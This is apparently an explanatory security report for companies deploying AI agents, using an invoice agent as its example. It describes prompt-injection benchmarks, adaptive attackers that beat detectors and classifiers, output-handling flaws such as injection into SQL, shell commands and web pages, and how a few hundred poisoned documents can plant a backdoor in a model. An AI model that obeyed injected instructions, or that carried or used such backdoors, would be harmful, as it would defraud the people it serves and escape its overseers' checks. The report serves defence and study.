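| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% | – |

The September success rate for a single attempt against Fable 5.1 was 0.1%, based on five successes in 7,124 runs, so a few more would have changed it considerably. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from another company, and Anthropic reports success rates between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts for most of the others.

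This comparison should be read with some care because Anthropic published it and its own models did best. However, Gray Swan ran the tests, and one known difference in conditions favours the other companies. Their models ran as publicly available services that may include protections against injection, while the Claude models ran without Anthropic's special protections. Anthropic also left out models that the contests had targeted, because attackers had tailored their entries to those models. That is sensible, but it means attackers had less chance to tailor their attacks to the models in the table than they would in a contest aimed at those models.

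OpenAI uses a different measure. According to VentureBeat, the GPT-5.5 system card gives a robustness score, where higher is better, for known attacks that arrive through connectors, the links between a model and outside services such as email. This score can't be converted into a success rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's scenarios, so a buyer who wants to compare suppliers needs results from the same test run on both.

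### Why the score for Opus 5 more than doubled

Between July and September, the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Anthropic doesn't explain the rise, but it does report that the test had gained nine new scenarios and about 670 new attacks from Gray Swan's second-quarter contests. If the original 28 scenarios still averaged 2.0%, and all scenarios count equally, the nine new ones would have to average about 13.5% to bring the overall rate to 4.8%. Some of the new attacks may have targeted the old scenarios, so the real gap between old and new scenarios is probably smaller.

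For the September version, Anthropic also switched on classifiers that block requests related to cyberattacks or biological weapons. When a classifier blocks a request, an earlier model can answer instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Harder attacks and scenarios are a likelier cause of the higher score than these fallbacks. Although Opus 4.8, the usual fallback, had done worse than Opus 5 in July, Anthropic found that fallbacks did no harm on this benchmark. With Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded in 0.06% of runs that fell back and 0.07% of those that didn't. With Fable 5, the rates were 1.13% and 1.43%.

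A company that approved Opus 5 in July because of the 2.0% figure would have been relying on a result based on attacks devised by early 2026. The 1.0% figure for Fable 5.1 will have the same limitation as attackers develop new methods.

### What the low rates cover

Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 involved graphical interfaces, where the success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. The invoice agent calls tools, so the 0.0% figure fits it best. If the company had it log into the bank's website and click through the payment form instead, the 4.1% figure would apply.

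The benchmark also covers only actions that an accounts clerk would recognise as harmful. It does not measure the small alterations that Gong and colleagues tested, so a result of 0.0% for tool use does not show that an agent would resist an attack that makes an invoice wrong by 4%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. However, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the card's comparison. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model from October, refused more malicious computer-use requests than Opus 5.5 but resisted fewer attacks on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly because of its results in graphical interfaces. How often a model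 refuses malicious users is evidently a poor guide to how well it resists injected instructions. Anthropic announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Attackers who adjust to the defence

All 1,804 attacks existed before the test began. A real attacker who meets a new defence will look for a way round it, but until 2025 many researchers didn't allow for this in their evaluations. They tested their defences against known attacks and reported attack success rates close to zero.

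*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks that adapted to each defence. The defences included prompts that reminded the model of its task, retraining, input filters and checks kept secret from the attacker. A program proposed attacks, scored how close each came to succeeding, kept the best candidates and tried again. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time. People competing for prizes also got past the defences they faced.

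The nine-in-ten success rate can't be assumed for attacks on a working product, because the researchers had far more tries, and often far more knowledge of the defence, than an attacker emailing an invoice to a company they know little about. But the paper does show that a near-zero success rate on a fixed set of attacks means only that those attacks no longer work. Anthropic cites the paper as its reason for not relying on fixed benchmarks alone.

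To test coding agents, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human attackers. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the latest ones, with 200 attempts at each scenario. The test is severe in some ways because Shade has trained on the same scenarios, though adapting it only to older models makes the test milder.

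The September card has results for two versions of Shade. Gray Swan trained the second version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with the number of scenarios broken (out of 40) in brackets. All four models used extended thinking, meaning they wrote out their reasoning before acting.

| Model | First attacker | With detectors | Stronger attacker | With detectors |
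|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

Successes are concentrated in some scenarios here too. When the first attacker faced Fable 5.1 without detectors, it never succeeded in nine of the 40 scenarios, although 200 independent attempts with a 9.26% chance of success each would almost certainly break every scenario.

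Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, did far better against the first attacker than the two Fable models and Opus 5. It also did best against the second attacker when no detectors were running, but its attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 19.47%. Opus 5's rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93%, and it did worse than Fable 5.1 against the second attacker after doing better against the first. The differences between attackers are larger than most of the differences between models, so anyone quoting a rate from this table should also name the attacker.

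### When a different model answers

Fable 5.1 looks poor against the first attacker mainly because the older Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses. The blocking classifier for cyberattacks fired so often in these coding tasks that most requests fell back to Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests fell back to Opus 4.8, and again no attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

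Those zeros may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because it answered only the requests that the classifier hadn't flagged, which could have contained gentler attacks on average. Still, a safeguard meant to stop people from misusing the model for hacking passed the injected text to a model that was less able to resist it. Fallback also accounts for much of the apparent decline in Opus 5's resistance. Shade's success rate against it rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, by which time Opus 4.8 was serving 57% of its requests. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

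The same thing happened to a lesser degree when agents worked in a web browser. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, and 29 attempts succeeded, 21 of them after a fallback to another model. A company that chooses a model for its resistance to injection needs to know which model will answer when suspicious content appears in the context, because that is when the fallback tends to happen.

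### Training the model to resist

Developers' main defence inside the model is to train it on many examples of injected instructions, rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. They also train it to follow an instruction hierarchy. Training doesn't guarantee that the model will behave this way, so its effectiveness has to be measured.

Tests with the same scenarios show progress. Gray Swan's attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. In the July browser test, the success rate per attempt fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't separate the effect of training from other changes, but greater capability alone can't explain the improvement. Claude Mythos 5 is more capable than Sonnet 5, yet 29.7% of the browser attacks succeeded against it, compared with 0.93% against Sonnet 5. Pogorelec also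 reports that Haiku 5.5, a budget model, largely matched Anthropic's most advanced models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use.

Professional testers wrote the browser attacks, and they developed the September version against Opus 4.7. A newer model's low score on those attacks could mean that it resists injection in general, or that it resists the kind of attack that worked on its predecessor. The stronger version of Shade suggests that the second explanation accounts for much of the improvement in coding, since it raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 from a level that made the problem look nearly solved to above 90%.

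Training on more attack examples doesn't necessarily improve protection. PIPETTE, a November 2026 study, found that training on a larger collection of attacks gave weaker protection in three of the four set-ups it compared. The size of a supplier's attack collection is therefore weak evidence of how well its product works.

Extended thinking can matter as much as the choice of model. In the September test of graphical interfaces, Shade succeeded in 0.18% of attempts on Opus 5 with thinking on and 3.57% with it off. The July card had reported the second figure as 0.39%, but Gray Swan later found that a change in default settings had left thinking on in runs labelled as having it off. In coding, thinking halved the stronger attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5, from 40.30% to 19.47%, but the rate against Opus 5 was slightly higher with thinking on. If the company turned thinking off to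 make its invoice agent faster, it couldn't assume that a published rate still applied.

### Detectors around the model

A detector inspects material before the model acts on it and flags anything that looks like an injected instruction. Anthropic calls its detectors probes, and they examine the results that tools return. For the invoice agent, a probe would check the text of each email and attachment after the harness fetches it and before the model chooses its next step.

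In the coding test, the detectors cut the success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 by about 78% for both attackers, from 9.26% to 2.05% for the first and from 56.87% to 12.80% for the stronger one. They reduced the number of scenarios broken by much less, from 31 to 18 for the first attacker and from 38 to 36 for the stronger one. Detectors make each attempt less likely to work, but an attacker with 200 attempts can usually still succeed.

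They also helped some models much more than others. The stronger attacker's success fell by 80% against Opus 5 but only by 19% against Sonnet 5. If the model and the detector failed independently, the detector should remove about the same share of successful attacks for both models. A plausible explanation is that Sonnet 5 already resists the attacks that are easy to detect, so the ones that succeed against it are more likely to get past the detector too. Multiplying the two layers' failure rates would then greatly underestimate how often attacks get past both. A company can measure that rate only by testing the layers together.

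In graphical interfaces, Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2 of 2,800 attempts without the detectors and 2 of 2,800 with them, so the detectors had little room to improve the result.

Anthropic's strongest protection, auto mode, adds a second classifier that checks the model's outgoing tool calls and blocks any that look dangerous. The first classifier might miss an invoice that makes a payment to a new account sound routine, but the second would still check the payment itself. With auto mode on, none of the 1,100 browser attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, compared with 29 without safeguards. One attempt succeeded against Fable 5, after a fallback to Opus 4.8. In July, auto mode had reduced the success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%.

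These are the best results Anthropic reports, and they come from the least demanding test of the defence. The attackers had developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, not auto mode, and they had ten attempts per scenario, compared with Shade's 200. By Nasr and colleagues' standard, the zero result shows that auto mode stops attacks that weren't designed to beat it. Many real attacks will be like that, since a criminal who sends the same email to thousands of companies may not know what systems any of them use. But an attacker with one valuable target and an account on the same product could practise against auto mode first.

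### The cost to ordinary work

Attack success rates should be reported with the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes with the defence on, because an agent that ignored everything it read would resist every prompt injection but couldn't do tasks such as paying an invoice. Anthropic's tables compare attack success rates with and without detectors but don't include the same comparison for legitimate tasks.

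These defences have some known drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledges that the blocking classifiers on Fable 5.1 will stop some harmless requests, because it chose a wide safety margin while it works on their accuracy. Some requests fall back to an older model instead of being blocked. Extended thinking adds time and expense to every step, even though the great majority involve no attack.

False alarms are likely to be the detector's main drawback for the invoice agent. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 genuine emails a month and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them. The clerk then has to check those 20 emails by hand. If two real attacks arrive in the same month and the detector catches both, 20 of its 22 alarms are false. A clerk who has released 20 harmless emails in a row may well release the next one without reading it closely, and a stricter detector would give the clerk even more emails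 to check.

Better tuning cannot remove every false alarm. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument about claimed approvals implies that a detector seeing only the message must treat an honest supplier and a fraudster alike when both send the same sentence.

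## What goes wrong when other software trusts what a model writes?

Software should trust a model's output no more than the least trusted text in the model's context. If the invoice agent has read a supplier's email, the database should treat the agent's next query as though the supplier had written it. Suppliers won't have influenced most of these queries, but the database can't tell which ones they did influence, and the detectors that might have caught those earlier miss some attacks.

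OWASP advises developers to treat the model like any other user and to check what it sends. This applies even when a trusted clerk made the request. Programmers easily break this rule because the model's text seems to come from inside the company. A query the model writes, for example, reaches the database from the company's own harness and under its login. Having the model summarise a supplier's attachment first doesn't help, since the supplier could influence the summary too.

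Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe how eight long-known kinds of attack on web applications could work through a language model. They argue that the model usually lets an attacker reach an old weakness and seldom creates a new one. Most of the remedies are also old, and the right one depends on where the model's output goes.

### Web pages

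A browser displays some of the text it receives and runs the rest as code. If the invoice agent's daily summary contains a script and the internal web page inserts the summary unchanged, the script runs in the clerk's browser. In this attack, called cross-site scripting, the script can read what the clerk can see and act under the clerk's login. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe Johann Rehberger's demonstration against DeepSeek's chat service, in which the chat page ran a script in the model's answer. The script could read the token that kept the user logged in.

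The standard remedy is to encode the output for its destination. Before inserting the summary, the page converts characters that have a special meaning in web code into equivalents that the browser displays as ordinary text. Each destination needs its own encoding, because text that is harmless on a web page may be dangerous in a database command. OWASP also recommends a content security policy, a set of rules that limits which scripts and outside addresses the browser lets a page use.

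Software has to encode messages at the point of display. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) asked AI coding agents to repair known flaws, including one in the chat application ChuanhuChatGPT (CVE-2024-3402), where the display component's built-in protection had been switched off. One agent added encoding to the code that prepares messages. This stopped three variants of the attack, but some messages reached the page by another path. The application's developers had fixed the flaw by switching the protection back on, which covered every message.

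### Links, images and other addresses

Encoding doesn't stop a page from leaking data through the address of an ordinary link or image, which is how data got out in EchoLeak. The usual remedy is to let the page fetch only from a list of allowed addresses.

A tool that runs on a company's own server and fetches URLs can also expose the company to server-side request forgery. The server can often reach internal systems that outsiders can't, so an attacker who influences the URL can use the tool to reach them too. This threatens confidentiality if the internal system returns data, and integrity if the request can change something.

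Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested this with a chatbot for concert tickets. The chatbot had one tool, which fetched any address the model supplied, and ran on the same machine as an administrative service that outsiders couldn't contact. The researchers tried four direct attacks ten times each on seven models in April 2026. Llama 3.3 made the forbidden request in all 40 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 never did.

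They then put a list of allowed addresses in the system prompt and told the model to refuse any others. This stopped every direct attack on every model but was less reliable against instructions planted in a concert review. With the list in place, the planted instructions succeeded against Llama in all ten attempts, up from six without it, while successes against OpenAI's gpt-oss fell from five to none. These figures don't isolate the list's effect, because the researchers had also changed the planted text to get round it. The ten attempts also took place in one conversation, so they aren't independent. Even so, Llama's result shows that a model can ignore a list that exists only in its instructions.

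The application itself should enforce the list. Better still, the model could supply only a concert's identifier, and ordinary code could build the address. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also recommend network rules that block outgoing connections by default, which would still protect internal systems if the application's check failed.

### Database queries

Parameterised queries work well when a programmer has written the query and the model only fills in a value, such as a supplier's name. OWASP recommends them for every database operation that involves model output. But Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out that parameterised queries are not enough when the model writes the query itself. A command to delete the supplier table is valid SQL, and adding placeholders would not change what it does.

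*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) examines chatbots that write their own database queries. The researchers used LangChain, a popular framework for connecting models to other software, to build a chatbot for a job site, and gave it a database login with full access. With LangChain's standard prompt, GPT-3.5 deleted tables, changed records and revealed other users' data on request in all 30 runs of each test. The researchers then instructed the model to only read data and to show users only their own records, but their attacks got past both instructions. They also reproduced most of their attacks on six other models.

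Those models are now old, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian had no success with similar techniques against newer ones. The tests of the defences are less dated, because three of the four defences don't depend on a model detecting an attack.

| What the attacker achieved | What stopped it |
|---|---|
| Deleted tables or changed records through the chat | Database permissions that allow only reading |
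| Read other users' data through the chat | Rewriting the query, or loading the user's own data in advance |
| Changed a record through text planted in a job advert | Read-only permissions, or a second model checking query results |
| Made the chatbot tell other users that there were no jobs | A second model checking query results |

Software can rewrite the model's query so that it can read only the logged-in user's rows. This took about two milliseconds, compared with about 0.4 seconds for the second model. Read-only permissions stopped the chatbot from changing data, but not from reading data it shouldn't.

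The attack in the last row also began with text planted in an advert. When someone asked about jobs, the chatbot ran a legitimate query and the database returned the correct records, including that advert, but the model then gave a false answer. No control on the query could have prevented this. The second model did catch it, but that model is also open to prompt injection.

A check on a query should look at what the database is about to do, because the words alone can mislead. LlamaIndex, another framework, ran model-written SQL in a way that let an attacker create files on the server (CVE-2024-12911). In Ma and colleagues' repair tests, a coding agent tried to fix this by rejecting queries that contained dangerous words, but the filter also rejected harmless queries that used "attach" as a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead used a database feature that allows or refuses each action before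 it runs.

### Code interpreters and command shells

Some applications run short programs that the model writes. Anyone who can influence such a program can do whatever the account running it can do, so integrity, confidentiality and control may all fail at once.

In an early version of LangChain, the PALChain component ran code from the model without checking it (CVE-2023-36095). The flaw received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, list it among 20 flaws they found in 11 frameworks. LlamaIndex fixed a similar flaw, but the researchers bypassed the fix through a third-party library.

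Vanna.AI, a library that turns questions into database queries, had a less obvious version of the problem (CVE-2024-5565). It could also chart the results, and this feature was on by default. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) explains that the model wrote new code for each chart, which Vanna then ran. As a result, anyone who could ask a question in an application with charts enabled could run their own code on its server. The database accepted only valid SQL, but a valid query can still contain text that misleads the model when it writes the chart code. Vanna's maintainer responded with a guide to hardening the software, which left much of the work to the companies using it.

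In 2026, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building agents, that attackers could exploit even if the agent had no feature for running code (CVE-2026-26030). The model supplied a value for filtering the results of the agent's search tool. According to SoftwareSeni's *From Prompt to Shell*, the toolkit inserted that value into a line of Python and ran it. Microsoft (2026) showed that a single prompt could start a program on the computer running the agent. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.9. Microsoft fixed it in version 1.39.4 of the Python toolkit, and the advisory's workaround is to avoid the affected in-memory store in production. An auditor who looked only at the agent's list of tools would probably have missed the flaw, because the tool involved was a search function.

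The safest remedy is to avoid running model-written code where a fixed function would do. The invoice agent doesn't need to write a program to add up an invoice. If an application must run such code, it should do so in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to the company's credentials or network.

Sandboxes vary in strength. PandasAI, a data analysis library, restricted which words and functions the code could use, but Liu and colleagues found ways around these restrictions. Auto-GPT, an early agent, ran code in containers, which isolate a program from the rest of the computer. Other researchers had already escaped these containers because the agent could overwrite their configuration file. A few applications run the code in the user's browser, which protects the server but slows loading and limits which libraries the code can use.

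Passing text to a command shell needs the same care, because the shell runs text as instructions to the operating system. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a tool for managing Amazon cloud services that built its shell commands unsafely (CVE-2025-5277). The tool ran on programmers' own machines. An outsider might not have been able to contact it directly, but text in a project file could influence a coding assistant that was allowed to call it. A safer tool would let the model choose from a fixed set of operations and pass each value separately, so that no value could run as a second command.

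### Saved data that turns back into objects

Programs often save objects, such as an agent's settings or the state of a conversation, as text, and a deserialiser later rebuilds them. If the text can specify which kind of object to build, an attacker who influences the text may be able to make the program create something harmful.

LangChain had a flaw of this kind until December 2025 (CVE-2025-68664). LangChain marks its own saved objects with a reserved label, but according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), two functions for saving data failed to neutralise that label when it appeared in ordinary data. LangChain would therefore treat a user's data as one of its own objects when loading it. INCIBE gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3. BeyondMachines' *Critical LangChain serialization flaw enables secret extraction and arbitrary code execution* warns that attackers could have extracted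 environment variables, which often hold passwords and keys, and might have been able to run code.

LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. The flaw resembles a model's failure to distinguish who wrote a piece of text, but programmers can fix this one completely because ordinary code decides what the label means. More generally, a program that loads model output should check it against a strict schema, which lists the permitted fields and the type of value each may hold, and reject anything else. The text should never determine which kind of object the program builds.

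### Another agent

An agent may also pass its output to another agent. Suppose the company adds a payment agent that acts on messages from the invoice agent. Those messages could include a supplier's hidden instructions, which the payment agent would receive as input from a trusted source. If the payment agent has wider access than the invoice agent, the supplier could influence the more privileged agent without contacting it directly.

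In an OWASP example, an extension serves two models but has administrative functions that only the more privileged one should use. The extension doesn't check a reply from the other model, a public general-purpose chatbot, and the reply triggers one of those functions, shutting the extension down for maintenance.

A schema reduces this risk by replacing free text with a few narrow fields, such as an invoice number and an amount. A free-text comments field would let instructions back in. The receiving system should also check whether the sender is allowed to request the action, and treat the message as no more trustworthy than the supplier's email.

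### What the studies counted

Ma and colleagues tried to separate flaws that involve a model's behaviour from ordinary bugs in AI software. Five security researchers examined 2,888 published vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components. Only 116 were related to language models under the study's definitions, and 41 of those needed a model to take part in the attack.

| What happened to the model's output | Flaws |
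|---|---|
| The software ran it as code | 20 |
| The software ran it as a database query | 7 |
| It chose a tool or supplied the tool's values | 7 |
| The software displayed it unsafely | 4 |
| The software parsed it or passed it on unsafely | 3 |
| **Total** | **41** |

Of the 41 flaws, 21 were rated "critical", the highest severity. Output flaws could still be common in deployed agents despite the low total, because the components all came from a programme that pays researchers to find flaws in open-source AI software. A company's own code for connecting a model to its database would never appear there. Flaws that let an attacker run code may also be overrepresented, since they attract the most attention.

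*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), a study of security advisories on GitHub, also found mostly familiar weaknesses, chiefly code injection, command injection and unsafe deserialisation. Improper output handling is now last in OWASP's top ten, according to SC Media, but a flaw that ranks low in a general list can still be serious in a particular agent.

Besides frameworks, Liu and colleagues attacked 51 finished applications that seemed likely to run model-written code, and succeeded against 17. They could run code in 16 of these and tamper with database queries in the other. In 14, they gained lasting remote control of the server. They succeeded against 58% of the applications whose source code they could read and 11% of the rest. Neither rate is an estimate for applications in general, because the researchers chose likely targets, and many of the failed attacks were on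 applications that had crashed or couldn't run code.

The flaws are also hard to repair automatically. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of coding agents and models, which fixed about a quarter of the 41 flaws on average. The most common failure was a repair that left the software working but still open to attack. Today's best models are newer and may do better. A company that asks a coding agent to fix an output flaw should still test the repaired software against several forms of the attack and check that it does its ordinary work.

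### Valid output can still be wrong

Most of these remedies deal with malformed output, a kind of text that the destination should never accept in that place, such as a script where a supplier's name belongs. Software can often detect this from the text alone, but it can't detect a false statement that way, and the invoice agent's payment orders show why.

| Field | What a schema can confirm | What it can't confirm |
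|---|---|---|
| Supplier number | It has the right format | The invoice came from that supplier |
| Bank account | The length and check digits are valid | The account belongs to that supplier |
| Amount | It is a positive sum in euros | The company owes it |
| Payment date | It is a real date in the future | The supplier agreed to it |

Suppose a forged invoice asks for €4,200 to be paid into a new account. The agent writes a payment order with every field complete and correctly formatted, so it passes schema validation. The money goes to a thief, even though no software has misread anything. The marketplace agent that refunded $175 too much also made a valid call to the right tool.

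To catch false output, the software has to compare it with a record that the attacker can't change. The payment tool could check the account number against the supplier database and reject the payment if they differ. A simpler design would remove the account number from the schema, so that the model supplies only a supplier number and a purchase order, and the tool looks up the account. An attacker then couldn't falsify the account number through the model. But the model would still choose which supplier to pay, so the tool should also confirm that the purchase order belongs to that supplier and is unpaid.

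Output can also be accurate but unauthorised. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount a case, published in November 2025, in which a shop's chatbot looked up orders by number, using numbers that followed a predictable pattern. The chatbot answered correctly formatted requests accurately, but it disclosed customers' email addresses and delivery details without checking that the order belonged to the person asking.

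The remedy is to search only the logged-in customer's orders. The customer's identity has to come from the application's login system. When Pedro and colleagues told their chatbot which user was logged in and instructed it to protect everyone else's data, a user could still get past the instruction by claiming to be someone else.

These checks work only if the company's records are correct. When a supplier changes banks, someone has to update the database, and if an agent does so from an email, the thief could email his own account number and have it recorded as the supplier's. An employee should confirm the change by calling a telephone number the company already had. A new supplier has no earlier record to compare with, so the company has to verify the account independently before the agent may pay it.

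## How much bad data does it take to corrupt a model in training?

In an October 2025 experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Other planted behaviours have needed far more bad data, and some have depended on what else was in the training set, so no single number covers every case. But the amounts are small enough that a company can't assume its model is sound just because the developer trained it mostly on good text.

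### What an attacker might want

During pretraining, a model predicts the next token in a passage, and software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the real token more likely. It does this whether the passage is true or false. Over billions of tokens, these adjustments give the model its knowledge and habits. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples and reward the kinds of answers that people prefer.

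An attacker who only wants to degrade a model can make it worse at everything. An invoice agent built on that model might misread amounts from every supplier, and ordinary tests would probably reveal the problem.

A subtler attacker wants the model to make errors only on chosen inputs. The agent might handle most invoices well but treat one supplier's overcharges as normal. A test would catch this only if it covered that supplier.

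A backdoor is even harder to find because the bad behaviour, called the payload, appears only with a trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that gives the right capital city even when the user suggests a wrong one. If the question starts with a certain odd phrase, the model accepts the user's wrong answer. On questions without the phrase, it is still about 88% accurate, as it was before the poisoning, so an accuracy test on such questions would not reveal the backdoor.

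### Where bad data gets in

Getting text into a training set is harder than putting it on the web. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten popular datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and showed that it was feasible. Some datasets were lists of web addresses, so anyone who later took over an address could change what developers downloaded. Others were built from copies of sites such as Wikipedia, taken at particular times, and could include a malicious edit that a moderator had not yet reversed. At the time, the researchers knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

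In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied a more widely available route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They simulated the attack on stored copies of pages, without posting anything online. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Together, these figures imply that an attacker would succeed on about 0.13% of pages. To get 250 poisoned pages into a training set, the attacker would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages, most of which don't take comments. Automated posting makes that feasible, but it is much more work than writing 250 documents.

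Attackers can also reach a model through its fine-tuning data. A company may buy examples, hire contractors to write them, generate them with another model or download a shared dataset. It may also train on users' ratings and corrections, which lets anyone who can submit feedback influence the model. If the company fine-tuned its invoice agent on three years of invoices, its suppliers would have written much of the training set.

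A company that downloads a finished model also inherits any changes earlier owners made to it. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, point to more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose names indicate that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have had millions of downloads. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer, poisoned such a model in about an hour for less than $100. An attacker with the model's files can also alter the parameters directly, without training data, as The Hacker News (2026) notes.

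### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether it takes more poisoned documents to corrupt a larger model. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and randomly scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. With three runs of each combination, they trained 72 models in total.

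The attack aimed only to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the output, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 meant the writing was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while output without the trigger stayed normal. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

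Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. If installing a backdoor requires a share *f* of *D* training tokens, and each poisoned document contains *t* tokens, the attacker needs *fD/t* documents, which grows in proportion to the training set. If it instead requires a fixed number of documents, *N*, their share of the training set is *Nt/D*, which shrinks as the set grows.

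The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows how many poisoned documents each model would have needed if they had to make up the same share of its training data as in the smallest model.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed at a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
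| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

A set of 250 documents was enough to poison the largest model too. Adding clean text to dilute this kind of poison may not help, and collecting text from more of the web gives attackers more places to plant poisoned documents.

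The number of poisoned documents needed may still rise a little with model size. The researchers tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents, so each model's threshold could lie between 100 and 250. The largest model's threshold could therefore be up to 2.5 times the smallest model's, though its training set was almost 22 times as large.

This is likely because the trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so more clean data gives the model almost no examples of the trigger followed by normal writing to counteract the poisoned ones. Clean training can still weaken a backdoor. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the effect slowly faded as they continued training on clean data.

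The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning data so that a trigger made models comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, found that a small, constant number of examples could also plant a backdoor in a classifier meant to block dangerous material. But the percentage of poisoned examples mattered in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, which describes an attack that gives a model a particular attitude. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000.

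### From gibberish to harmful actions

If the invoice agent's model produced gibberish, its payment orders would fail validation and invoices would pile up, but no money would go to a thief. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour.

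In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a more dangerous attack, a backdoor that makes an agent download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer by typed commands.

The backdoor survived the agent training. One trigger was a kind of file path that could appear in a user's ordinary request. Given 32 tries at each request, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of the requests, and the smallest did so for 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string planted in material the agent read, the largest agent's rate was 10.5%. Before the agent training, the poisoned and clean 4-billion-parameter models scored almost the same on general ability tests,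 at 58.5% and 58.3%.

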